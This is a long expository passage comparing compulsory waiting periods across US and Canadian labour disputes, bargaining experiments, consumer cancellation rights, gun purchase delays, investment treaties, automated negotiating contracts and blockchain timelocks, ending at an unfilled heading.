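The board of inquiry may not recommend terms. Congress feared that recommendations would come to work like arbitration awards, according to *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions* (1953) by Rehmus, a federal mediator who had worked on one of these disputes. Boards work fast because the president cannot go to court without their report. The board in the 1968 dock dispute took less than a day.

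Between 1947 and 1968, presidents used the procedure in 29 disputes and obtained 25 injunctions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969). Only the coal miners, in 1949–50, ignored theirs. Of the 25 disputes with injunctions, 23 involved a strike at some stage. The parties settled 13 of these during the 80 days, three afterwards without another strike, and seven only after a strike that followed the injunction. Six of those seven were at Atlantic and Gulf ports.

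The 13 settlements make the injunction look more effective than it was. Many of the strikes had already gone on for weeks or months when the court stopped them, so both sides had already suffered from them. In the copper industry in 1951, the most important parties had agreed the day before the board of inquiry first met. The cooling-off period also came late for the public. Strikes in these disputes led to the loss of 85 million working days, almost half of them in the steel strike of 1959, which had lasted nearly four months before the injunction took effect.

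The vote on the employer's last offer did nothing to produce agreement. Workers rejected the offer in 12 of the 15 ballots, and the other three had no official result. At the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in 1948, workers rejected the offer by 771 votes to 26, and their union reached a settlement two weeks later, four days after the injunction ended. Rehmus explains that union leaders want a heavy vote against the offer to justify how they have bargained, so they turn from negotiating to campaigning. Employers also have a reason to hold something back from an offer they expect employees to reject.

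U.S. presidents have used the Taft-Hartley procedure 37 times, but rarely since the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service, the parties settled about half of these disputes, and workers went on to strike in nine (cited in Transport Topics, *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*, 2024).

The Taft-Hartley Act's 80-day cooling-off period was last used in 2002, against a lockout. Employers had closed 29 Pacific ports to members of the dockworkers' union, and President George W. Bush was worried about trade and military supplies. In *United States v. Pacific Maritime Association*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved an injunction on terms that both sides had accepted. The two sides reached a tentative contract that November, within the 80 days.

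In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers closed 36 ports from Maine to Texas. President Joe Biden refused to seek an injunction, despite lobbying by manufacturers and retailers, and told the port companies to bargain. The two sides agreed on wages after three days, and the union went back to work while negotiations continued on the other issues.

### The longer wait on the railways

A railway contract stays in force until the two sides change it or complete every step the Railway Labor Act requires. After direct talks fail, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, mediates for as long as it thinks useful. The agency therefore controls when a strike can become lawful. Once it decides mediation has failed, it offers arbitration. If either side refuses, both must wait another 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act*.

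The president can then create an emergency board if the dispute threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transport. Unlike a Taft-Hartley board of inquiry, an emergency board usually recommends terms, though neither side has to accept them.

Publicly funded commuter railways have a longer process. If the president does not act, either side or the governor of an affected state can require a board. If the board's report does not lead to a settlement, any of them can require a second board, which must choose the more reasonable of the two sides' final offers. Its choice isn't binding either, but if it chooses the railway's offer and employees strike anyway, they cannot draw railway unemployment benefits during the strike.

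| Stage | Most railways, and airlines | Commuter railways |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | No time limit | No time limit |
| After a refusal to arbitrate | 30 days | 30 days |
| Emergency boards | 60 days: 30 for the report and 30 afterwards | 240 days: 120 for each of two boards |
| Longest wait after mediation ends | 90 days | 270 days |

Congress can intervene after these steps. In 1917 the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over interstate commerce allows it to set railway employees' terms when bargaining fails. The Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (2023) describes several ways Congress has intervened. In a dispute at the Maine Central Railroad, it added 60 days to the cooling-off period. At the Chicago and North Western, it imposed the emergency board's recommendations. Other laws sent disputes to binding arbitration. Congress has never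 imposed terms in a Taft-Hartley emergency.

Emergency boards used to be more common. The official list, *Presidential Emergency Boards*, had reached number 190 by May 1979, and the board for the 2022 national rail dispute was number 250. *Emergency Strikes Revisited* (Rehmus, 1990) found that the use of boards on the railways had fallen substantially by the 1980s, while intervention by Congress had become relatively common.

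The 2022 dispute between freight railways and their unions went through every stage. They had been negotiating since November 2019, and mediation ended that summer. President Biden created an emergency board in July, just before the 30-day wait ran out. In August the board recommended raises of 24 percent over five years and advised the unions to drop their demand for paid sick leave. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 15 September, a day before a strike would have become lawful.

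Members of eight unions approved their tentative agreements, but members of four rejected theirs. The unions had agreed to extend the cooling-off period, and a national strike could have begun on 9 December. On 2 December President Biden signed a law that imposed the tentative agreements on all twelve unions. The House of Representatives had also passed a measure on sick leave, but it failed in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes and won 52 to 43.

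Congress did not intervene in the two latest commuter rail strikes. About 450 NJ Transit train drivers struck for three days from 16 May 2025, after two emergency boards had reported and union members had rejected a proposed contract.

In September 2025, five unions at the Long Island Rail Road, which serves New York's eastern suburbs, could have gone on strike within days, but they asked President Trump for an emergency board instead. The waiting periods for that board and a second one ran from 18 September 2025 to 16 May 2026, and the strike began the day they ended. It was the railway's first strike since 1994 and affected about 250,000 daily riders, according to This Was News' *News on May 16, 2026* (2026), which summarises an Associated Press report. The unions wanted raises of 16 percent over four years, and the railway's owner wanted new employees to pay more for health care. Progressive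 Railroading's *LIRR, Metra workers ratify contracts with BLET* and a companion report on the clerks' union show that members of at least two of the unions later approved contracts.

The 240 extra days did not prevent this strike. In 2014, however, the railway and its unions settled under the same procedure a few days before a strike deadline. Such cases cannot show how many strikes would have happened without the wait.

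### Evidence from Canadian provinces

Canada allows a better test, because each province sets most of its own labour law and many have changed it. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) compared 4,340 private-sector negotiations from 1967 to 1993, each covering at least 500 workers, to estimate how strikes and wages varied with the law in force. It allowed for differences between industries, regions, unions and years. To study the length of strikes, it also used data on 12,929 strikes of all sizes.

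Several provinces required a union to go through conciliation before it could strike. A government official tried to help the two sides agree, and in some provinces a board then published recommendations. Many provinces also required a cooling-off period of two days to three weeks, and some required a majority of the union's members to vote for a strike.

| Rule | Chance of a strike | Length of strikes | Wages |
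|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days' cooling-off | About 1 point lower, not significant | No clear effect | About 4 percent lower |
| Conciliation by an official | 1 to 2 points lower, not significant | Longer, mostly not significant | No clear effect |
| Conciliation by an official and a board | About 4 points lower, not significant | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Compulsory strike vote | 7 to 8 points lower | Shorter; significant among strikes of all sizes | No clear effect |

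The changes in the chance of a strike are in percentage points. Overall, 16 percent of large private-sector negotiations led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days.

The estimate for cooling-off periods is too imprecise to show that they have no effect. Its margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a ten-day period could greatly reduce strikes or increase them. The longest period in the study was also far shorter than American cooling-off periods.

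Earlier studies were more favourable to conciliation. In the 1980s, Gunderson, Kervin and Reid found that conciliation significantly reduced the number of strikes. Cramton and colleagues reproduced that result for 1971 to 1985, but when they used the longer period, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that unions and employers already adopt helpful procedures voluntarily, so a law requiring them adds little.

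Compulsory strike votes worked better, apparently because some leaders call strikes that most members do not support. Gunderson and Melino estimated in 1990 that these votes shortened strikes by about 7 days, and Cramton and colleagues estimated about 16 days. Letting employers demand a vote on their last offer did not significantly change the number of strikes. The Taft-Hartley procedure requires such a vote automatically.

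Cramton and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain why a short wait might change so little. In their model, the union does not know how much the employer can afford. Every employer has a reason to say it cannot pay more, but one that endures a costly strike rather than raise its offer gives the union some evidence that this is true. During a cooling-off period the employer loses much less by holding out, so the union learns less each day than it would during a strike.

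The same model predicts slightly lower wages, because a union that has to keep working has a weaker threat. The estimated effect is much larger. A worker who would otherwise have settled for $20 an hour would get about $19.20 after a ten-day wait. A delay that barely affected strikes seems unlikely to lower wages that much. Many provinces adopted, dropped or changed a cooling-off period during these years. If they tended to make these changes when wages were already shifting for other reasons, the estimate would wrongly include part of that shift. The study tested for this kind of problem with a ban on replacing strikers, but not with cooling-off periods.

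### Holding back for the next stage

Rehmus disputes the idea, implied by the name "cooling-off period", that strikes come from anger, arguing that people who negotiate for major industries are experienced and take their positions deliberately. They make their final concessions when a strike is about to start, because a strike would hurt both sides. An injunction against the strike removes that pressure until the injunction is about to expire. Harry Bridges, who led the West Coast dockworkers, told a board of inquiry in 1948 that he would use the cooling-off period as a "warming-up period" to prepare for a strike.

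Expecting a cooling-off period can affect bargaining before the period begins. If a later stage might bring a better offer or an imposed settlement, each side has a reason to hold back concessions. Arbitration researchers call this the chilling effect.

Suppose a union demands a 26 percent raise, a railway offers 14, and both expect Congress to impose the midpoint, 20. If the union lowers its demand to 22, the expected settlement falls to 18 and the union gains nothing in return. The railway loses in the same way if it raises its offer. Both may therefore wait for Congress, even if they would have agreed on 20 percent to avoid a strike.

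The second board in commuter railway disputes reduces this problem by choosing one side's whole offer. If the board thinks a 20 percent raise is fair and the railway offers 17 percent, it will reject a union demand for 26 percent but accept one for 22 percent, so the union has a reason to moderate its demand. This incentive is weaker than in binding arbitration because the union can still strike if the board chooses the railway's offer.

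The board of inquiry in the 1948 West Coast shipping dispute found that the possibility of an injunction had relieved the pressure to settle. The record of the Atlantic and Gulf docks also fits the objection. Between 1947 and 1968, employers and the union there negotiated nine contracts and two wage increases, and presidents used the emergency procedure seven times. But a dock strike does unusually wide damage, so presidents would have intervened often there even if neither side had held back concessions in advance.

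In the national rail dispute, both sides had a reason to wait. The railways could hope that Congress would impose the emergency board's terms, which left out sick leave, while the unions could hope that it would add sick leave. Congress imposed terms without it, but several large railways still granted some paid sick days in 2023 through separate agreements with unions.

Expected intervention can also speed up a settlement if both sides dislike what comes next. In a 1948 telephone dispute, the parties settled soon after President Harry Truman appointed a board of inquiry, before it had reported. The effect depends on whether at least one side expects to do better in the next stage than under a deal now.

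Rehmus found that negotiations usually stopped when a board of inquiry began work, often in the last two weeks before a deadline, when the parties would normally have been settling. A president can try to avoid this chilling effect by letting the parties bargain until the deadline, but if they fail to settle, a strike lasts at least several days before a court can stop it.

Delay may also favour one side. LeRoy and Johnson argue that unions in steel, shipping and the docks lost public support and bargaining power because of injunctions, and did worse in nearly every case. The Canadian wage estimate is consistent with this. Some union leaders may still welcome an injunction, because it spares them from leading a strike their members do not really want.

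### Protecting people outside the dispute

Defenders of compulsory delay reply that it can be worthwhile even if it does not bring agreement. A stoppage may hurt commuters, farmers and patients more than it hurts either side, although they have no part in the negotiations. In an interview with the University of Illinois, LeRoy criticised many of the Taft-Hartley Act's limits on strikes but called its emergency provision a good law that protects the public in rare cases.

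If a strike happens anyway, the delay helps outsiders only to the extent that they can use it to prepare. Suppose a ten-day port strike would cost them $100 million a day. If importers use an 80-day wait to build up stocks and reroute cargo, and this halves the losses, the wait saves $500 million. It saves much less if the goods are perishable or no other port can handle them, and it increases the losses if it moves the strike into harvest or the Christmas season.

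Ocasio (2026) reports in *Some Long Island employers leaned into remote work* that some employers kept operating during the rail strike by using remote work and contingency plans from the pandemic. Those plans would have been useful even without a 240-day wait, but they did not help people who had to work in person. The railway's owner ran a limited rush-hour shuttle bus service for essential workers.

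The case for delay also depends on how much harm a strike would do. LeRoy and Johnson found that courts had often treated national inconvenience as a danger to national health, and that later economic research sharply contradicted the courts' findings about the effects of strikes. They recommended abolishing the injunctions or keeping them only for threats to national defence.

Rehmus preferred to have the president ask both sides for a postponement, which he thought they would almost always grant. The rail unions agreed to extend their wait in 2022. A voluntary delay gives the public the same time to prepare without making the union feel that the government has taken the employer's side. A union is less likely to agree when waiting would mean missing its best moment to strike, such as the weeks before Christmas at a port, which may also be when outsiders most need protection.

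## Experiments and consumer rules on waiting

Pauses in strikes and interwar disputes came with mediation, inquiries and outside pressure, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the pause itself. In an experiment, they can change the wait and keep almost everything else the same. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people usually reject very low ones.

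### Ten minutes and twenty-four hours

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University split €10 in pairs. All the responders saw their offer straight away. Half decided immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The others filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. The questionnaires covered favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles or social justice, but the topic made no difference to the decisions.

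In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a larger experiment online with 1,250 participants, mostly students. The proposer could offer only €5 or €2 out of €10. Responders answered at once, then received an unexpected email 24 hours later inviting them to change their answer. One group played for cash and the other for lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average, in a draw for six prizes of €500.

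| Experiment and offer | Wait | Accepted at once | Accepted after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, €1 in cash | 10 minutes | 0 percent | 66 percent |
| Grimm and Mengel, €2 in cash | 10 minutes | 16 percent | 75 percent |
| Oechssler and colleagues, €2 in cash | 24 hours | 57 percent | 61 percent |
| Oechssler and colleagues, two lottery tickets | 24 hours | 72 percent | 79 percent |

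The one-day wait had a much smaller effect than the ten-minute wait, so the length of the delay cannot explain the difference unless the shorter wait calms people more. (In 2001, Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg found no effect from a one-hour wait.) The stakes cannot explain the difference either, since responders in both experiments turned down the same €2 in cash.

Only 16 percent of the Maastricht students accepted €2 straight away, compared with 57 percent of the online players, so far more of the students could change their minds after a delay. The Maastricht figures are also less reliable, because each version of the experiment had only 42 responders, spread over every size of offer. The online players had already given an answer before they waited. People dislike contradicting themselves, so a wait may do less once they have taken a position. The same may apply to unions and governments,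 which have usually announced their demands well before a cooling-off period begins.

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. They reason that people treat a small chance of €500 as more important than €2 in cash, even though the two are worth the same on average. The evidence is thin, and no participant in either experiment faced a serious loss. In the lottery group, 11 responders switched from rejecting the low offer to accepting it and three switched the other way. In the cash group, nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting. The change in the lottery group is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that waiting makes people more hostile.

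The players' own accounts suggest that they were still annoyed when they made their final decision. When they recalled that decision, responders with the low offer reported more anger than those with an even split, and their anger was about the same whether they were offered lottery tickets or cash. Most of those who switched to accepting lottery tickets gave a practical reason, such as "two lottery tickets are better than none". A day's wait seems to have given them time to think about the prize rather than simply to calm down.

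By increasing acceptances, a compulsory pause can help the side that makes a harsh offer, much as the Canadian estimates suggest that cooling-off periods lower wages. In Maastricht, an offer of €2 earned the proposer about €6 on average when the responder had to wait, and about €1.30 when the responder could answer at once. An even split could earn at most €5. Proposers knew about the delay in advance and made somewhat lower offers when there was one.

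### Cancelling a purchase

Consumer law puts the waiting period after the decision, so a buyer can sign at once and then has a few days to cancel the contract for free.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets buyers cancel most purchases of $25 or more from a seller who comes to their home, and most purchases of $130 or more at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. They have until midnight on the third business day after the sale. Another federal law gives borrowers three business days to cancel some loans secured on their homes. Neither rule covers ordinary purchases in shops or online.

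The EU's right to withdraw is much wider. People who buy online, by telephone or from a doorstep seller generally have 14 days to cancel without giving a reason, and for goods the period starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer usually pays to return the goods. Perishable and made-to-measure goods are among the exceptions. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right, it lasts up to a year longer.

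These rules deal with different problems. A doorstep buyer may sign under pressure, and an online buyer cannot examine the goods before buying. Eidenmueller's *Why Withdrawal Rights?* treats both distorted preferences and one-sided information as possible reasons to relax the principle that people must keep their promises.

*The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Posner, 2011) focuses on information. In its model, a right to withdraw lets buyers learn about goods by having them, but sellers lose money because returned goods are worth less.

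Suppose a coat costs €100 online, and the buyer finds at home that it doesn't fit and is worth only €20 to her. The shop can resell the tried-on coat for €95, so returning it saves €75 of value. Suppose instead that she wears the coat to a wedding and a week of parties, after which it is worth €80 to her but the shop could resell it for only €60. With a full refund she would send it back, which wastes €20. If she had to pay €40 for the wear, her refund would be €60 and she would keep the coat. In this example, the best exit price is the value the coat has lost.

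Under EU law, a buyer who withdraws from a purchase after handling the goods more than is necessary to check them owes the seller for the loss in value. Without that rule, the right to withdraw would create the moral hazard that Hoeppner (2014), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, identifies as the main drawback of cooling-off periods.

Ben-Shahar and Posner's defence is strongest for a default rule, one that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A buyer who is sure of her size could give up the right to return goods in exchange for a lower price. EU buyers cannot waive this right, so sellers must spread the cost of returns over all buyers. American law seldom requires sellers to accept returns, but many promise to do so anyway. This suggests that the right is often worth more to buyers than it costs sellers, at least for goods that lose little value once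 opened.

### Why few buyers cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses that must offer three-day cancellation and found that few of their customers use it. He told Marketplace (2024) that the low cancellation rate might mean sellers offer better deals because they know customers can back out, or that the right does no good at all. He added that the right costs sellers little more than some paper when the customer keeps the contract.

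An Australian experiment supports the less flattering explanation. Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University used an online survey of 759 consumers to compare cooling-off periods with opt-ins, according to Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*. With a cooling-off period, the sale stands unless the buyer cancels, while with an opt-in, it lapses unless the buyer confirms it. Harrison reports that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better.

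Harrison and Newton suggest that this result could arise because people value things more once they own them, prefer to leave matters as they are and like to be consistent with their earlier choices. The desire for consistency may also have held back the online players in the ultimatum game.

A buyer has to act to use a cancellation right, so the purchase stands if the buyer does nothing. With a wait before a strike, the union has to take a further step when the wait ends, so no strike happens if it does nothing. Requiring buyers to opt in after a wait would similarly protect hesitant buyers who do nothing, but it would also cancel some sales that buyers wanted and forgot to confirm.

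### Waiting for a gun

Some American states require a wait, usually two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. A buyer's suicidal impulse or anger may pass in that time. These laws provide large-scale evidence on the effects of delay before an irreversible act.

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin examined every change in US state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere, controlling for income, age, alcohol consumption and other factors. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17 percent, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly.

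As with the Canadian strike laws, states may have adopted waiting periods when the trend was already shifting, so Luca and colleagues also studied a change that the federal government imposed. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait in 19 states that would not otherwise have had one. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17 percent.

The Brady Act also required background checks, which makes the effect of the wait hard to isolate. Luca and colleagues estimate the two effects separately, but their figure for background checks varies with the statistical model. In 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook had found no clear effect of the same law on homicide. Luca and colleagues attribute their clearer result to classifying 16 states differently. They acknowledge that they could not control for everything that changed at different times in different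 states, such as policing and drug use. When they let each state follow its own long-run trend, their homicide result remains but their suicide result disappears.

Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, found almost no effect on gun homicides. Their central estimate is a 1 percent fall, with a 95 percent range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes a 17 percent fall. They measured year-to-year changes in the first five years after a law took effect, so slow trends unrelated to the law are less likely to distort their result. They also assumed in advance that a single gun law rarely changes deaths by more than about 20 percent, which pulls large estimates towards zero.

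The evidence on suicide points more consistently to a benefit, though its size is uncertain. Schell and colleagues estimated a 2 percent fall in gun suicides. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found a fall of about 5 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which is consistent with some buyers driving across the border to avoid the delay.

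Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12 percent and find that each additional day lowers them further. Some of their other figures are hard to believe. They report 14.4 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 white people but only 0.92 fewer per 100,000 people overall, although most Americans are white. After states repealed their waiting periods, suicides without guns rose by 12.6 percent, far more than gun suicides did. Easier access to guns would not cause that, so something else was probably changing in those states.

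The research organisation RAND reviewed 207 studies of gun laws for its latest assessment (RAND (2026)). Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but limited evidence on gun homicides in particular.

Even if the higher estimates are right, they do not carry over easily to wars and strikes. A waiting period keeps a gun from a single person in crisis, who is acting on a feeling that may pass within days. Governments and unions already have the means to act, and they can use the time to prepare.

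### Waiting before suing a state

Gun dealers enforce a waiting period by keeping the gun until it ends. Many investment treaties also require a wait but have no comparable way to enforce it. An investor in a dispute with a government must notify the government and then try to settle, commonly for three to six months, before starting arbitration. The treaties seldom specify what happens to an investor who files early, so each tribunal has to decide.

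In *Lauder v. Czech Republic* (2001), an American investor filed his claim less than three weeks after giving notice, although the treaty required a six-month wait. The tribunal treated the wait as a procedural rule rather than a limit on its power to hear the case, and it heard the case because it thought insisting on the wait would be too formalistic. In *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* (2008), another tribunal reasoned that an investor should not have to wait six months when settlement is plainly impossible.

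By contrast, the tribunal in *Murphy v. Ecuador* (2010) dismissed the oil company Murphy's case because it had skipped a six-month waiting period. Murphy had filed within days of its notice and argued that talks would have been futile. The tribunal answered that nobody could know this without trying them. Murphy started again before a different tribunal and won nearly $20 million in 2016, after years of delay and a second set of legal fees.

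If tribunals follow *Lauder*, an investor loses nothing by filing early, and the waiting period restrains only those who were willing to negotiate. If they follow *Murphy*, investors have a strong reason to wait, but a small mistake about dates can waste years of expensive litigation. In *Western NIS v. Ukraine* (2006), the tribunal suspended the case so that the investor could give proper notice and the two sides could negotiate. Under this approach, an investor gains no time by filing early, and the government still gets the months of talks the treaty provides for.

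## Exit penalties and time delays written into software

When an investor skips a waiting period, arbitrators decide the consequences only afterwards. Software can apply rules set in advance, by automatically charging a party that leaves or by refusing to act until a set time has passed. Computer scientists have studied automatic exit charges since the 1990s, for programs that trade on their owners' behalf. Blockchain developers use compulsory delays to protect users' money.

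### Three objections to listing contingencies

Early negotiating programs with self-interested owners made fully binding contracts. Game theorists had instead proposed contingency contracts, whose terms change with later events. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) raises three objections to using such contracts in automated negotiation.

The owner often doesn't know every event that might matter, and programming in the known ones is laborious and invites mistakes. Events can also matter in combination, so twenty events that may or may not happen give more than a million cases. In a busy market, each of the other negotiations is such an event. Sometimes only one side can see an event, and that side may lie if the truth would cost it money. The governments in Bagwell and Staiger's model have the same problem with political pressure.

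In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), Sandholm and Lesser proposed letting either agent leave a contract for any reason if it pays the other a decommitment penalty fixed in advance. They call this a leveled commitment contract because the size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when the penalty is zero to complete when it is high enough. The parties don't have to list the events that would justify leaving or verify that one has occurred.

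### A deal that only an exit makes possible

Suppose one program acts for a buyer who needs a task done and another for a supplier who could do it. The contract states a price and the penalty each side must pay if it backs out. Before the work begins, each side will receive an outside offer. Both know in advance how likely the possible offers are, but each will see only its own.

In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the price the buyer could get elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the pay the supplier could get elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. If they wait, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no binding contract suits both.

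Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5 and let only the buyer leave, for a penalty of 12.5. The buyer leaves if its outside price is below 40, because that price plus the penalty is then less than 52.5. This happens 40 percent of the time, and the outside price in those cases averages 20.

- The buyer expects to pay 0.4 × (20 + 12.5) + 0.6 × 52.5 = 44.5, instead of 50.
- The supplier expects to earn 0.4 × (55 + 12.5) + 0.6 × 52.5 = 58.5, instead of 55.

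Both gain because the buyer now stays in the contract only when the alternative is expensive. At this price, any penalty between 2.5 and about 30 makes the deal acceptable to both. Without a penalty, the supplier would expect only 53.8 and refuse. If the penalty were above 30, the buyer would leave too rarely to justify paying 52.5.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

If both sides can leave, each has a reason to hold back from leaving. Suppose the contract is worth 52.5 to the supplier, the penalty for leaving is 20 for the supplier and 30 for the buyer, and the supplier must decide first. A truthful supplier compares only its own two options, so it leaves if its outside offer beats the contract by more than its penalty, meaning an offer above 72.5.

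A strategic supplier also considers that the buyer may leave, which would free the supplier and pay it 30. The buyer will do so if its outside price is below 22.5, a 22.5 percent chance. With an outside offer of 80, the supplier gets 80 − 20 = 60 by leaving. If it stays, it expects 0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 65.4, so it stays. If *p* is the chance that the buyer leaves, the supplier leaves only when its offer exceeds

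price + (own penalty + *p* × buyer's penalty) / (1 − *p*),

which here is about 87 instead of 72.5.

Some contracts therefore stay in force when both sides would be better off ending them. If the supplier has an offer of 80 and the buyer could pay 40 elsewhere, neither leaves. If the supplier left, it would earn 60 instead of 52.5, and the buyer would pay 20 instead of 52.5. Even with this waste, the buyer expects to pay about 45.8 under the contract and the supplier expects to earn about 61.7, so both do better than they would by waiting for outside offers.

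The order of decisions changes how much each side holds back. A buyer that decides second already knows whether the supplier has left, so it gains nothing by waiting and acts truthfully. If both decide at once, both hold back. The table uses a price of 52.5, with penalties of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. A truthful buyer would leave for a price below 26.25, and a truthful supplier for one above 82.5.

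| Rule | Buyer leaves if it can pay less than | Supplier leaves if it can earn more than | Buyer expects to pay | Supplier expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier decides first | 26.25 | 102.5 | 47.1 | 60.2 |
| Both decide at once; if both leave, both pay | 20.5 | 90.2 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| Both decide at once; if both leave, neither pays | 19.0 | 88.7 | 44.7 | 59.7 |

Compared with waiting, the two sides together gain about 8.2 points under the first rule and 9.9 under the others. The first rule does worse here only because these penalties do not suit it. Sandholm and Zhou (1999) prove in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that all the rules give the same total once the price and penalties are optimised for each. In this example that total is about 13.5 points. A perfect contingency contract would give about 15.2, but only if each side could check the other's offer.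 The equality fails when the agents are not risk-neutral, that is, when they care about the size of a risk as well as the average result.

Sandholm and Lesser also prove that a leveled contract can beat a binding one when a binding one is possible. For any binding contract, some leveled contract gives both parties more on average, provided there is some chance that the buyer's outside price will be lower than the supplier's average outside offer. (A chance that the supplier's offer will exceed the buyer's average price has the same effect. The proof also assumes that outside offers have limits.)

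Since the total is the same under each rule, a market designer can choose one for practical reasons. Deciding in turn is easier for the agent that goes last, so each agent has a reason to go last. To make simultaneous decisions work without a trusted third party, Sandholm and Lesser have each agent encrypt its decision, send it, and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted message.

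### Mistaken and short-sighted agents

These results assume that both agents know the true odds. If only one side's outside offer is uncertain, an agent with accurate beliefs gets what it expects, and mistakes hurt only the agent that makes them. Suppose a supplier turns down a guaranteed 55 for a contract that pays 60 but lets the buyer leave for a fee of 10. The supplier thinks the buyer's outside price will be between 50 and 150, so it expects the buyer to stay. The true range is 0 to 100, and the buyer leaves half the time. If the supplier has no other work by then, it earns 35 on average. The buyer, who knew the odds, pays 47.5 on average instead of 50.

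If both sides' offers are uncertain, one agent's mistake can also hurt the other. A supplier that wrongly expects the buyer to leave will stay in the contract to collect the buyer's penalty, so the buyer doesn't receive the penalty the supplier would have paid to leave.

Chains of contracts in real markets are too complex to solve exactly, so Andersson and Sandholm simulated them in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000). Some agents looked ahead, while myopic ones considered only the current deal. The size of the penalty mattered less when agents looked ahead. When penalties were low, selfish myopic agents reached a better total result than myopic agents that tried to maximise everyone's welfare, and they reached it faster. In every setting, low penalties worked best, ahead of both binding contracts and free exit.

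When exit penalties are low, programs can also get stuck in a loop of leaving and remaking the same deals. Sandholm and Lesser recommend penalties that rise over time. If the programs are myopic, the increase must depend at least partly on a shared clock, because a clock that restarts with each new contract lets the loop continue.

Designers of early systems set the penalties themselves. In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser (2011) let the agents bargain over the penalty along with the price. In their simulations, this produced higher total welfare than fixed penalties or penalties set as a percentage of the price. Mitsubishi was among the companies that tried leveled contracts early on, using them in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

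### Time to leave before the rules change

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold money. Ethereum, a large blockchain, can process only a few dozen transactions a second, so many people use layer-two networks, which process transactions separately and post compressed records to Ethereum. Smart contracts on Ethereum hold the users' deposits, and whoever can replace those contracts can take the money or change the terms for withdrawing it.

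A timelock is a smart contract that holds an approved change for a fixed time before it takes effect. Users who dislike the change can withdraw before then, and the time they have to do so is called the exit window. Unlike a treaty's notice period, which keeps the leaving state bound while the others prepare, a timelock restrains those changing the rules so that others can leave under the old ones.

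Arbitrum is a layer-two network governed by holders of its token, who form the Arbitrum DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation). Under Arbitrum DAO's *AIP 6*, a change to the core contracts waits three days on Arbitrum, takes seven more days to pass to Ethereum, and waits another three there. According to the network's constitution, quoted in *Arbitrum L2 Time Lock Delay Proposal Security Review*, the first wait gives objectors time to start withdrawing their funds.

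A withdrawal from such a network usually takes about a week, so a user has to start within roughly six days of the vote to finish before day 13. A later proposal to the Arbitrum DAO would lengthen the first wait to eight days, giving users about eleven days to start. Token holders had earlier shown little interest in longer delays. In the January 2024 vote recorded in Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), 83.8 percent chose to require nine of twelve signatures on the network's security council, and only 0.4 percent chose a longer delay alone.

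Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a widely used rating system, a Stage 1 network must give users at least seven days to leave before any upgrade that does not come from its security council. A Stage 2 network must give at least 30 days, even if token holders voted for the change. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) examined 129 projects and found that about 86 percent allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. In about half, an operator could also freeze withdrawals, which would make an exit window useless.

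### Two emergencies in April 2026

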